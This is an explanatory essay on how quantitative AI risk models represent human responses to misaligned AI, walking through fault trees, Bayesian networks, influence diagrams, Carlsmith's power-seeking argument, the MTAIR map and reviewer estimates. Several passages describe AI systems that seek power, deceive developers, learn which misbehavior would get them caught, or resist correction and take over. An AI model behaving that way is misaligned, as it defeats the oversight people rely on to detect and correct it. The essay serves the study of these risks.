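# How formal AI risk models represent human decisions

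## Trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

A formal AI risk model calculates how likely an AI system is to cause a particular harm. The analyst breaks the path to the harm into steps, assigns each step a probability and combines the probabilities by fixed rules, so anyone who doubts the result can look for the step they disagree with. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply three quantities: how often something sets off a dangerous sequence of events, the probability that the sequence then runs to its end, and the size of the harm if it does. A model of AI catastrophe can be simpler, covering one sequence and one enormous harm and producing a single probability.

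AI risk models include human decisions as well as the behavior of machines. An AI system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Whether this ends in catastrophe depends partly on how the developers respond to signs of it. They might hold back a release, pause training, shut the system down, or carry on as before. Anyone who builds a risk model has to represent that choice somehow, and the model's result can depend heavily on how they do it.

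The available tools are decades old and come from nuclear and aerospace engineering and from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and found no consensus on which formalism suits which class of AI risk. Their candidates include event trees, fault trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams.

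### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from an initial event and branches forward in time. In *Event tree*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a version for reactors in which the initial event is a challenge to the plant's operation. Each branch point represents a plant system that works or fails, and every path ends in either safe recovery or damage to the reactor core.

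The branches can also be things people do. AIChE's *HRA Event Tree*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, covers trees whose limbs include human actions (HRA is human reliability analysis). The arithmetic rests on two rules. Every branch after the first carries a conditional probability, which is the probability of that branch given the path leading to it. And the branches that leave any one point add up to 1. The probability of a whole path is then a product. For a path on which a system is misaligned, an alarm sounds and the developer deploys anyway, it is

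P(misaligned) × P(alarm | misaligned) × P(deploys | misaligned and alarm)

where the upright bar means "given". To get the total risk, the analyst adds up the paths that end badly. There may be a lot of them: a tree with ten yes/no branch points in a row has 1,024 paths.

In a fault tree, the analyst starts with an undesired outcome, called the top event, and works backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) include human errors among these events, alongside hardware and software failures, in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a manual they wrote for NASA. Logic gates connect the layers of the tree. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does. If two events have probabilities p and q and are independent, meaning that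 learning about one gives no information about the other, the event above them has probability p × q with an AND gate and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) with an OR gate.

Suppose catastrophe requires a misaligned system AND a failed safeguard, and the safeguard fails if the alarm stays silent OR the developer ignores it. Catastrophe then occurs if the system is misaligned and the alarm stays silent, or if the system is misaligned and the developer ignores the alarm. Stamatelatos and colleagues call each of these combinations a minimal cut set, because it is sufficient for catastrophe and contains no unnecessary events. Minimal cut sets are often the most useful result of the analysis, because they show where a single human error could defeat all the other protections.

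Events in a fault tree are binary, so the analyst has to classify a developer who releases a suspect system to fifty trusted customers as either withholding it or deploying it. The tree also covers only the faults that the analyst judged realistic. If the analyst never considered that a company might ignore its own alarm, the tree has no path for that failure, and the calculated risk is too low.

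Treating failures as independent can understate risk. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, gives the example of a security system with two sensors that share a power supply. With invented numbers, if each sensor has a 10% chance of breaking on its own and the power supply has a 5% chance of failing, each sensor has a 14.5% chance of being out of action. Multiplying the two sensors' figures, as if their failures were independent, gives a 2.1% chance of losing both. The correct figure is about 6%, because a power failure disables both sensors. Similarly, two safety reviewers at the same company could both fail because they face the same launch date. Analysts can modify a fault tree to handle such common causes, but Shachter finds them easier to represent in a Bayesian network.

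### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network (Shachter's term is "belief network") is a diagram of uncertain variables joined by arrows. Each variable is a chance node, meaning that its value is uncertain and the modeller gives it probabilities. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Its conditional probability table lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The arrows may not form a loop. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

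P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Take four yes/no variables: whether an AI system is misaligned (m), whether an alarm sounds (a), whether the developer holds the system back or deploys it (r), and whether catastrophe follows (c). "Alarm" here covers any evidence that the system may be misaligned. With no structure at all, a modeller would need 15 separate numbers to describe how the four vary together. Now draw an arrow from misalignment to alarm, one from alarm to response, and one each from misalignment and response to catastrophe. The formula becomes

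P(m, a, r, c) = P(m) × P(a | m) × P(r | a) × P(c | m, r)

and nine numbers are enough: one for m, two for a, two for r and four for c.

The network needs fewer entries because it omits some arrows. It has no arrow from misalignment to response, so the modeller has assumed that the developer learns about misalignment only through the alarm. If engineers pass private doubts on to the chief executive, and those doubts don't count as part of the alarm, the assumption is false and no choice of numbers for the nine entries can correct it.

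Mistakes of this sort can be expensive and hard to see. Shachter recounts one from contract bidding. The accepted model, from 1956, assumed that a company which knows its own bid learns nothing more about a contract's value from its competitors' bids. In a drawn network, this assumption appears as a missing arrow. Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the error in 1971, after studying bidding on Gulf Coast oil leases that had cost companies many extra millions of dollars. The model had ignored the fact that winning an auction suggests the winner's own estimate was too high (the "winner's curse").

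Modellers usually draw the arrows from cause to effect, because people find it easier to think that way, and then reason from effect to cause. A network with an arrow from misalignment to alarm contains the probability of an alarm given misalignment. What a developer wants to know is the reverse, the probability of misalignment given an alarm. Bayes' theorem turns the first into the second:

P(m | a) = P(a | m) × P(m) / P(a)

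This ability to absorb evidence is one of the main attractions of Bayesian networks for AI risk, according to Jackson and colleagues, since test results and incident reports keep arriving. They also describe the drawbacks. A conditional probability table can grow exponentially with the number of parents. For example, a yes/no node with three yes/no parents needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten parents needs 1,024. Experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers even for small tables. The ban on loops is also a problem, because a developer's response to this year's system affects next year's system, which affects the next response. Shachter's solution is to give each variable a separate copy for each period, so that the arrows only run forward in time. This removes the loops but makes the network much bigger.

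### Influence diagrams

A Bayesian network assigns probabilities to everything it represents, including what people do. An influence diagram adds nodes for choices and for what the chooser wants. Howard and Matheson (2005), who invented influence diagrams, presented them in *Influence Diagrams* as a way to describe decision problems that computers could process and people without technical training could understand. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recalls that readers had to track down a 1981 technical report to see the article until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it more than twenty years later.

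A decision node is a variable whose value a decision maker chooses. The modeller lists its options but assigns them no probabilities. A utility node (often called a "value node") holds a number for how good or bad each outcome is for that decision maker. An information arc is an arrow into a decision node from a variable whose value the decision maker knows when choosing. A policy is a rule that fixes what the decision maker does for each thing they might observe. Solving the diagram means finding the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

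Shachter's standard illustration is a woman who must choose a holiday activity after seeing a forecast but before she knows the weather. The numbers here are invented. Good weather has probability 0.5. A hike is worth 10 to her in good weather and 0 in bad, and a museum is worth 6 either way. With no forecast, the hike has an expected utility of 5, so she picks the museum and gets 6. Suppose instead that she sees a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather. After a good forecast, the hike has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she hikes. After a bad one, it has an expected utility of only 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she goes to the museum and gets 6. Each forecast comes up half the time, so her best policy has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.

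The forecast raises her expected result from 6 to 7. This increase of 1 is the value of information, which is how much better a decision maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. In the diagram, it is the difference between the solution with the information arc and the solution without it. For a lone decision maker, free information can't have negative value, because she could always ignore it. If the forecast would never change her choice, its value is zero. A perfect forecast would raise her expected result to 8, so no information about the weather could be worth more than 2 to her.

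When there are several decisions in a row, the solver starts with the last one. For each set of facts the decision maker might know by then, it finds the option with the highest expected utility. It then treats those choices as settled while solving the decision before. This method requires "no forgetting", which means that at each decision the decision maker remembers all earlier choices and everything known when making them. A company with high staff turnover may not meet this condition. Analysts used to convert the diagram into a large decision tree to do the calculations. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (Shachter, 1986) presented an algorithm that finds the best policy directly on the diagram.

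Turning a chance node into a decision node, by redrawing its circle as a square, is only safe if the arrows stand for causes. Shachter shows why with a fuel tank and its gauge. A network with an arrow from tank to gauge and a network with the arrow reversed can describe the same statistics equally well. But if someone takes control of the gauge, the reversed network wrongly predicts that bending the needle to "full" will put fuel in the tank. A similar error could arise with data on AI developers. Suppose that companies which hold back suspect systems also have fewer accidents, mainly because cautious companies build safer systems. A modeller who took that correlation and turned "hold" into a decision node would overstate how much holding back a system reduces accidents.

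### Human response nodes

In a risk model, a human response node represents what people do about a dangerous or suspect AI system. It can be a branch in an event tree, a bottom event in a fault tree, a chance node in a Bayesian network or a decision node in an influence diagram.

Whether a model should represent a choice as a decision or as an uncertainty depends partly on whose model it is. Shachter gives the example of a medical screening test. For the patient, the treatment that follows the test result is a decision. The health care provider considering whether to offer the test does not control that choice, so she has to treat it as uncertain. Similarly, a developer modeling its own release would treat the release as a decision, while a regulator modeling that developer would treat it as uncertain.

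Modellers can write the node in at least four ways. They can give it a fixed probability, such as a 70% chance that the developer holds. They can make it a chance node with inputs, as the MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) does, so that the probability of holding depends on circumstances such as the strength of the evidence. They can make it a decision node and look for the best option, assuming that the model's user controls the choice. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) draws safety measures such as research review boards as decision nodes in its ASI-PATH model. Finally, modellers can give the people in the model goals, work out what those people would choose, and use the result as a prediction.

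### A running example

A small example allows a comparison of the four. It uses the same four variables as the network above, and all its numbers are invented, not estimated.

| Quantity | Probability |
|---|---|
| The system is misaligned | 0.2 |
| An alarm sounds, if the system is misaligned (the detection rate) | 0.6 |
| An alarm sounds, if it is not misaligned (the false-alarm rate) | 0.1 |
| Catastrophe, if the system is misaligned and the developer deploys | 0.5 |
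| Catastrophe, if the system is misaligned and the developer holds | 0.05 |
| Catastrophe, if the system is not misaligned | 0 |

Holding does not bring the risk to zero, since a misaligned system could still do damage from inside the company.

The table has no row for what the developer does. Before filling that gap, it helps to work out what the developer would learn from the alarm. An alarm can sound for two reasons, so

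P(alarm) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20

Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of misalignment after an alarm, and after silence:

P(misaligned | alarm) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

P(misaligned | no alarm) = (0.2 × 0.4) / 0.80 = 0.1

Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 are misaligned. The alarm sounds for 120 of these and for 80 harmless ones. It stays silent for the other 800, of which 80 are misaligned. An alarm therefore raises the probability of misalignment from 0.2 to 0.6, and silence lowers it to 0.1.

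If the developer always deploys, the total risk of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%. If it always holds, the risk is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%. The system and the alarm are the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the human response node. If the developer always deploys, achieving the same reduction by technical means would require lowering the probability of misalignment from 20% to 2%.

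Most developers presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. Write h for the probability that the developer holds when the system is in fact misaligned. Then

total risk = 0.2 × [0.05h + 0.5(1 − h)] = 0.10 − 0.09h

Holding back a harmless system doesn't appear in this formula because it doesn't affect whether a catastrophe occurs. But it delays the developer and reduces its revenue, and a modeller who wants to include those effects needs a utility node.

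The test for each method is to work out the value of improving the alarm so that its detection rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while its false-alarm rate stays at 0.1, a practical question for anyone who funds or builds ways of detecting misalignment. Part of the answer is the same for every method. The better alarm would sound for 180 of the 200 misaligned systems instead of 120. The probability of misalignment would be about 0.69 after an alarm (180 out of 260) and about 0.03 after silence (20 out of 740). But the formula for total risk does not include the detection rate. A better alarm can reduce the risk only by raising h, with each ten-point rise in h lowering the risk by 0.9 percentage points. How far it raises h depends entirely on how the modeller has written the human response node.

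## Human response as a fixed probability

The simplest way to write a human response node is to give it one probability and no inputs. Many people estimate the danger of AI more crudely, with a single number for the whole future. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that insiders usually state a "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, though there is no scientific method for calculating it. Anyone with a p(doom) of 20% must have assumed something about whether companies would hold back a dangerous system, but a listener can't tell from the number what they assumed.

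In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) replaced the single number with six. Several later models start from his argument, and most criticism of them traces to choices he made.

### Six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely misaligned AI is to permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He focused on what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, make plans and are strategically aware. Advanced systems are better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. Strategically aware systems understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He was concerned with one kind of misalignment, a tendency to seek power in ways nobody intended. Each of his probabilities is conditional on all the premises before it. The last column lists human choices that bear on each premise.

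| Premise | Probability | Human choices involved |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | Whether people keep funding and permitting the research |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | What companies, governments and customers want from AI |
| Alignment difficulty: safe APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | How developers test, and what risks they accept |
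| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | Who deploys, and how people react to earlier failures |
| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Whether people manage to stop it |
| Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None (it is a judgment of value) |

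The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. He would add a point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, without saying which premises had moved. He holds all these figures loosely. When he put low and high estimates into the premises, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate wandered between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

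The human response is spread over at least three of the six premises (alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment), but no premise states that people respond badly. The response appears only in the reasons he gives for the numbers.

He first asks why anyone would deploy an AI system that is going to seek power. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, people wouldn't fly, so we wouldn't see constant crashes. He imagines a group of decision makers with a misaligned system. What they do depends on what they believe about the system and which costs and benefits they count. Their beliefs depend on how thoroughly they have examined it, how good their tests are, and whether it is deceiving them. Profit, prestige, national power and the fear that a competitor will deploy first give them reasons to deploy it. The risk of lawsuits, regulation and a damaged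 reputation, along with concern for their own families, gives them reasons not to.

These are most of the components of a decision node, and Carlsmith draws them as a diagram, with arrows from beliefs and values to a comparison of the options. But the diagram has no numbers. Only his overall judgment enters the calculation, as part of the 40% for alignment difficulty and the 65% for high-impact failures.

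For simplicity, he also treats the decision makers as a single unit, though he stresses elsewhere that there may be many. Even if most are careful, he expects the less responsible ones to go ahead and the rest to come under pressure to follow. A single probability doesn't show how many actors it covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers each have a dangerous system, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding it back. The chance that at least one deploys is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The probability is the same if a single developer has a monopoly and a 65% chance of deploying. A regulator would want to limit the number of developers in the first case and change a reckless company's behavior in the second, but can't tell from the probability alone which case applies.

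Warning shots, which are visible but limited AI failures that could prompt a stronger response, account for part of the 35% chance that the high-impact premise is false. Carlsmith expects "a good number" of them before any very damaging failure, so the premise can be true only if people haven't responded adequately. He gives three reasons they might not. First, attention to a problem doesn't guarantee a solution, and developers may train away the visible behavior while leaving its cause in place. Second, more capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehavior would get them caught, so the warnings could stop while the danger grows. Third, some actors may know the risk and carry on. He compares this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem.

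The 40% for disempowerment depends on what he calls corrective feedback loops. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws and governments might sign agreements. There are precedents. Nuclear accidents contributed to a retreat from nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and humanity has so far declined to clone people. He doesn't think a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, would inevitably lead to human disempowerment.

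This 40% is conditional on the high-impact failures having happened. By then the world has seen smaller failures and not done enough about them, which is evidence about how it will handle the next one. An estimator who pictures an average government responding to an average emergency will set the number too low. Carlsmith acknowledges that people may not fully imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had turned out true. As a partial check, he redid the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. In this version, the 20% covers deployment, warning shots and correction.

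### How far the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the argument and give their own probabilities. Twelve did, though not all accepted the six-part structure. Their overall estimates of catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

Much of this disagreement is over the two premises that depend most on human response. The table also includes their product, the probability that high-impact failures happen and then grow into disempowerment, given the earlier premises.

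| | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% |
| An anonymous reviewer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| David Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |

Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher, and the anonymous reviewer arrive at similar products (13% and 9%) from nearly opposite views of how people behave, a disagreement that the products alone don't show. Aschenbrenner accepts that damaging failures are likely but thinks correcting them would be fairly easy, unless AI capabilities jump very quickly or many systems deceive people together for a long time. The anonymous reviewer expects warning shots and feedback loops to prevent the damaging failures, and has little hope if they don't. Emergency response is a good use of money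 if Aschenbrenner is right, but most of that money should go to early action if the reviewer is right.

Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, is pessimistic about civilization's response at every stage. His six probabilities multiply to about 44%, well below his stated overall estimate of 65%. He was one of the reviewers who worried that breaking an event into many stages biases the total downward. Another reviewer thought the discussion of deployment relied too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and too little on bias. This reviewer also wanted warning shots treated as a separate variable, which would have been a first step toward making the human response depend on other variables.

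### More software, the same six numbers

In 2023 members of the MTAIR project turned the argument into an interactive model using Analytica, a program for building influence diagrams. The model has roughly 150 objects. Users can enter their own probabilities or use any reviewer's, and they can combine the result with "outside view" considerations such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. The core calculation still multiplies six probabilities. The reviewers' median probability of existential catastrophe is 9.15%.

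The larger addition is that the model accounts for disagreement among reviewers. For each premise, it fits a probability distribution to their answers and carries the spread through to the total. Under one setting, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%. These percentages describe variation among experts, not variation among companies or governments.

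The model also draws the six inputs independently of one another, and its builders acknowledge that this is probably wrong. Human response is one reason why, since a person who expects governments to react badly to warning shots will probably expect them to react badly to a disaster as well. Suppose half of all experts think people respond well to danger and give 0.1 to both high-impact failures and disempowerment, while the other half think people respond badly and give 0.9 to both. The product is 0.01 for the optimists and 0.81 for the pessimists, so it averages 0.41. A model that draws the two answers separately will also generate imaginary experts who pair 0.1 with 0.9, and its average drops to 0.25. The general rule is

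E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E means the average and cov(x, y), the covariance, measures how far the two numbers rise and fall together. Setting the covariance to zero lowers the estimated risk whenever pessimism about one premise goes with pessimism about the other.

The project also held a workshop on the model with a group of research fellows, who raised a more basic problem. Detecting misalignment should affect whether anyone deploys the system, but the original model doesn't make clear how. The fellows also found the high-impact premise very hard to estimate because it covers very different worlds, including ones where people have already deployed well-behaved AI systems for defense, ones where warning shots have produced a strong response, and ones where a dangerous system has appeared too quickly for any response. A proper estimate would weight the damage in each world by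 that world's probability. Some participants asked whether money spent on defense should count toward the trillion dollars of damage. If it does, a strong and expensive human response would help make the "failure" premise true.

A separate reworking of the six-premise model, entered in an Open Philanthropy contest, added the timing of events. The original model covers whether each step happens but not how long it takes. The new version is a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic, and a complete solution to the alignment problem. Whichever happens first prevents the other two. The author surveyed people who follow AI risk, drew the timings from their answers and simulated the race thousands of times.

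The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one came, around 2054 to 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that used only these medians, the solution would always arrive too late. But about a fifth of the respondents put the solution first. When the model allowed for those cases, the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, even though the survey answers were the same. Some of that probability shifted to other disasters, so the total risk to humanity fell by less.

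Human choices can affect the result through timing. When the author moved the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070, the risk roughly halved, which gives a rough estimate of the value of a very long delay. The model doesn't estimate whether anyone would choose to delay. It also omits how governments might speed up or cut back safety research as the danger became clearer, a gap the author acknowledges. An exploratory variant added a test that reveals whether a system is aligned, because governments that saw a bad result might ban unsafe AI. This reduced the risk considerably further. Much of that reduction depends on the assumption that officials who learn of the danger will act on it, which a human response node should examine.

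### Refusal as a way to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne identify four main ways humanity might survive. Building extremely powerful AI could prove too hard (a "technical plateau"). Humanity could ban the research (a "cultural plateau"). Powerful systems could have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity. People could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity survives if any one of these works, so the probability of destruction is the product of the probabilities that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

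The calculation below uses the paper's illustrative figures. Each entry is the chance that a layer of protection works if the layers before it have failed.

| | Too hard to build | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
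| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.61% |

For the cultural plateau fan, the risk is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.4788, or about 48%. If this person thought a ban had no chance, the 0.7 would become 1 and the risk would rise to about 68%.

Cappelen and colleagues give refusal to build the technology its own column, whereas Carlsmith spreads it across several premises. This makes it easier to see what someone who expects a ban must assume. Their analysis looks ahead a few thousand years, so the ban has to last. Decision makers must come to think that AI is extremely dangerous and that the danger outweighs the benefits. They must then coordinate, even though each would profit from continuing while the others stopped. Cappelen and colleagues think that public reflection, persuasion by AI systems, or accidents might bring this about.

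Small accidents are likely but probably won't persuade anyone to ban AI development, whereas an accident big enough to do so is less likely. For a ban to follow, people must also be able to see that AI caused the accident and that no simple fix would have prevented it. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and a later system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since the harm is real and preventing any one accident may barely affect the chance of a ban.

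Still, their story links accidents to the chance of a ban, and their arithmetic leaves that link out. To illustrate with invented changes to the moderate optimist's figures, suppose better oversight raises the last layer's chance of working from 0.5 to 0.6. With everything else fixed, the risk falls from 6.25% to 5%. But if preventing accidents also lowers the chance of a ban from 0.5 to 0.4, the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%, and most of the benefit is lost. A modeller could enter the new figure for the ban by hand, but would first have to notice that it needed changing.

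### What happens by default

All these models treat survival as the default, the outcome if nobody does anything remarkable. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe is conjunctive, meaning that it happens only if every premise is true, so one false premise is enough for survival. The survival-story model has the same logical form, though it starts from a different place. Soares argues that survival is the conjunctive outcome, because many things have to go right and catastrophe follows if any of them doesn't.

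If the list of conditions is complete and the conditional probabilities are correct, listing the conditions for catastrophe gives the same risk as listing the conditions for survival. Carlsmith restated his premises in positive terms and still had a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a longer list raises their estimate of the default, the outcome that follows if any condition fails. A cautious estimator who gives 80% to each of six conditions for catastrophe gets a risk of 0.8⁶, or 26%. If the six conditions are for survival instead, the risk is 74%.

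The default outcome also includes any possibility the modeller forgot. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. For example, a company might release a system by accident even though nobody found it attractive to deploy. A conjunctive model of survival can instead overstate the risk, because a government that improvised a way to avoid catastrophe that the model didn't list would count as having failed.

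So the choice between the framings is partly a judgment about ordinary human behavior. Someone who thinks institutions usually muddle through, as they did in the Cold War, will tend to treat survival as the default. They may also suspect the other side of sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to prevent a disaster they can see coming. Soares expects incompetence and thinks a single reckless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If incentives keep everyone on their present course unless someone intervenes, catastrophe is the default. Neither framing seems right for every case, because institutions have much more room to muddle through a danger that builds slowly in public than one that any of a dozen companies could set off in a week.

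Eli Lifland, another of the reviewers, wanted to shift attention from avoiding a bad outcome to reaching a good one. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he suggests asking how likely humanity is to reach a fairly stable intermediate state, such as one where the major developers agree to slow down and use safer AI systems to police dangerous ones. He thinks a focus on catastrophe leads people to underrate the problem of having many actors. Someone estimating the chance that "the major developers agree to slow down" must at least consider who they are and why they would agree.

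The framing also changes how uncertainty about the inputs appears in the results. In the example of the two groups of experts, a model that draws the answers separately gets a product of 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81, each equally often. The average is 0.25, the same as if everyone had answered 0.5 to both questions, but the median is only 0.09. Similarly, when the MTAIR modellers added increasing uncertainty to Carlsmith's six numbers, the median risk dropped from 5% to about 0.75%, while the average hardly moved. If the product is the probability of survival, added uncertainty raises the median risk instead. Neither shift reflects new evidence about the world, so a reader who sees only the median could be wrongly reassured or alarmed. The average is the right figure for someone deciding what to do.

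### The running example

In the running example, suppose the developer holds with probability 0.5 whether or not the alarm sounds. Then h, the probability of holding a misaligned system, is 0.5, and the total risk is 0.10 − 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Raising the alarm's detection rate from 0.6 to 0.9 does not change this risk.

Of the 200 misaligned systems in every 1,000, the developer holds 60 of the 120 that set off the old alarm and 40 of the 80 that don't. With the better alarm, the developer holds 90 of the 180 that set it off and 10 of the 20 that don't. The total is 100 both times, so according to this model the extra detection is worth nothing, and a funder who relied on the model would never pay for a better alarm. This result follows from the modeller leaving out the arrow from alarm to response, which makes the developer equally likely to hold a system whether or not the alarm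 goes off.

An analyst can always change the number by hand. If the better alarm seems likely to raise the probability of holding a misaligned system to 0.7, the risk becomes 3.7%. But the 0.7 is the analyst's own estimate, and the model offers no check on it. The forum post *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* makes this kind of revision. It reports somewhat more hope about the response than a year earlier, because labs and officials were trying to change how they develop AI after a run of incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems. It gives a probability of 30%, citing continued doubt that developers could find and contain a rogue superintelligence in time. Readers can see the number and a reason for it, but they cannot work out what it should be after the next incident.

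A fixed probability is good enough for some purposes, because a skeptic can replace it in seconds and see how the result changes. In the running example, even someone who has no idea how the developer will behave learns that the risk lies between 1% and 10%. Carlsmith offered his probabilities mainly to make disagreement productive, and the reviews suggest that they did. Aschenbrenner and the anonymous reviewer could hardly have discovered how differently they see human response by comparing only their overall estimates of the risk.

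Using a fixed probability also avoids claiming knowledge that nobody has. The race model paper concedes that Carlsmith's model has an advantage in representing how governments will react, because it leaves out the mechanism and so can't get it wrong. A more detailed model has to specify the mechanism, and could be persuasive but mistaken.

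## Human response as a node with its own inputs

With a fixed probability, the developer in the running example is equally likely to hold a system whether or not the alarm sounds. To change this, the modeller draws an arrow from the alarm to the response and replaces the single number with a conditional probability table. Suppose the developer holds with probability 0.9 after an alarm and 0.4 after silence. The alarm sounds for a fifth of all systems, so the developer still holds half of them overall:

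0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

But it now holds more of the right ones. Among misaligned systems, the probability of holding is

h = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

and the total risk falls from 5.5% to 0.10 − 0.09 × 0.70 = 0.037, or 3.7%. An analyst who had noticed only that this developer holds back half its systems, and so used a fixed probability of 0.5, would overstate the risk by almost half.

Better detection is now worth something too. If the detection rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9, h rises to 0.85 and the risk falls to 2.35%. More generally, if the developer holds with probability r after an alarm and s after silence, and the detection rate is d, then

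total risk = 0.10 − 0.09 × [s + (r − s)d]

The benefit of detection depends on r − s, which is how much the alarm changes the developer's behavior. Here r − s is 0.5, so each ten-point improvement in detection lowers the risk by 0.45 percentage points. If r − s is zero, the formula reduces to the fixed-probability model and a better alarm does not lower the risk. A funder would therefore want to know whether the developer acts on the existing alarm before paying for a better one.

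### The MTAIR map

The MTAIR project tried to map how the main hypotheses in the debate about AI catastrophe depend on one another, and to turn that map into software that could take probabilities as inputs. David Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) introduced a sequence of posts presenting the map, and *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is a later summary report. Both build on an earlier diagram of the disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah.

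The map has two main kinds of node. A variable node stands for a hypothesis, a point of disagreement or an uncertain quantity. A module is a box containing a smaller model, which may include further modules. Small squares mark AND, OR or NOT logic. As in a Bayesian network, the arrows never form a loop.

Most of the arrows lead toward or away from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the project's term for machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do, or can quickly learn to. The technical paths to HLMI, the speed of progress and the success of various safety research programs are on one side, and two groups of bad outcomes are on the other. In the first group, a project with HLMI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome any opposition, and uses it in a way that causes an existential catastrophe. In the second,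 people lose control without any single project taking over. Their influence might fade gradually, automated systems might fail together, or competition might destroy most of what people value. The model ends at these points of no return and doesn't cover the catastrophe that follows.

Human responses to a dangerous system matter at several points on the map. They matter most in the module for correcting course after HLMI arrives and in the node for governments and other institutions that might stop a project from taking over.

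### Correcting course

In MTAIR, the world ends up with misaligned HLMI only if someone builds HLMI, nobody finds a way to align it beforehand, and people can't correct course afterward. Humanity could prevent the first condition by agreeing never to build HLMI, but the modellers acknowledge that they left this possibility out. The survival-story model, by contrast, has a separate column for a ban.

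The module for the third condition, "Correct course as we go", contains two routes to safety. In the first, AI systems that are nearly HLMI advance safety research faster than they advance AI capabilities. The modellers think this is more likely if early HLMI imitates or emulates humans, or if machines can work on the remaining safety problems. The second route works as a human response node: people catch a misbehaving system and fix it.

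Whether people succeed depends first on whether the HLMI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. If it is, the modellers expect that people can deal with dangerous behavior as it appears. If it isn't, two other inputs matter. People are less likely to notice misbehavior by a system that is deceptive or seeks influence over them. And if AI is progressing quickly when HLMI arrives, they have less time to act while the system becomes more capable. The probabilities in this table are invented, to show how such a node works.

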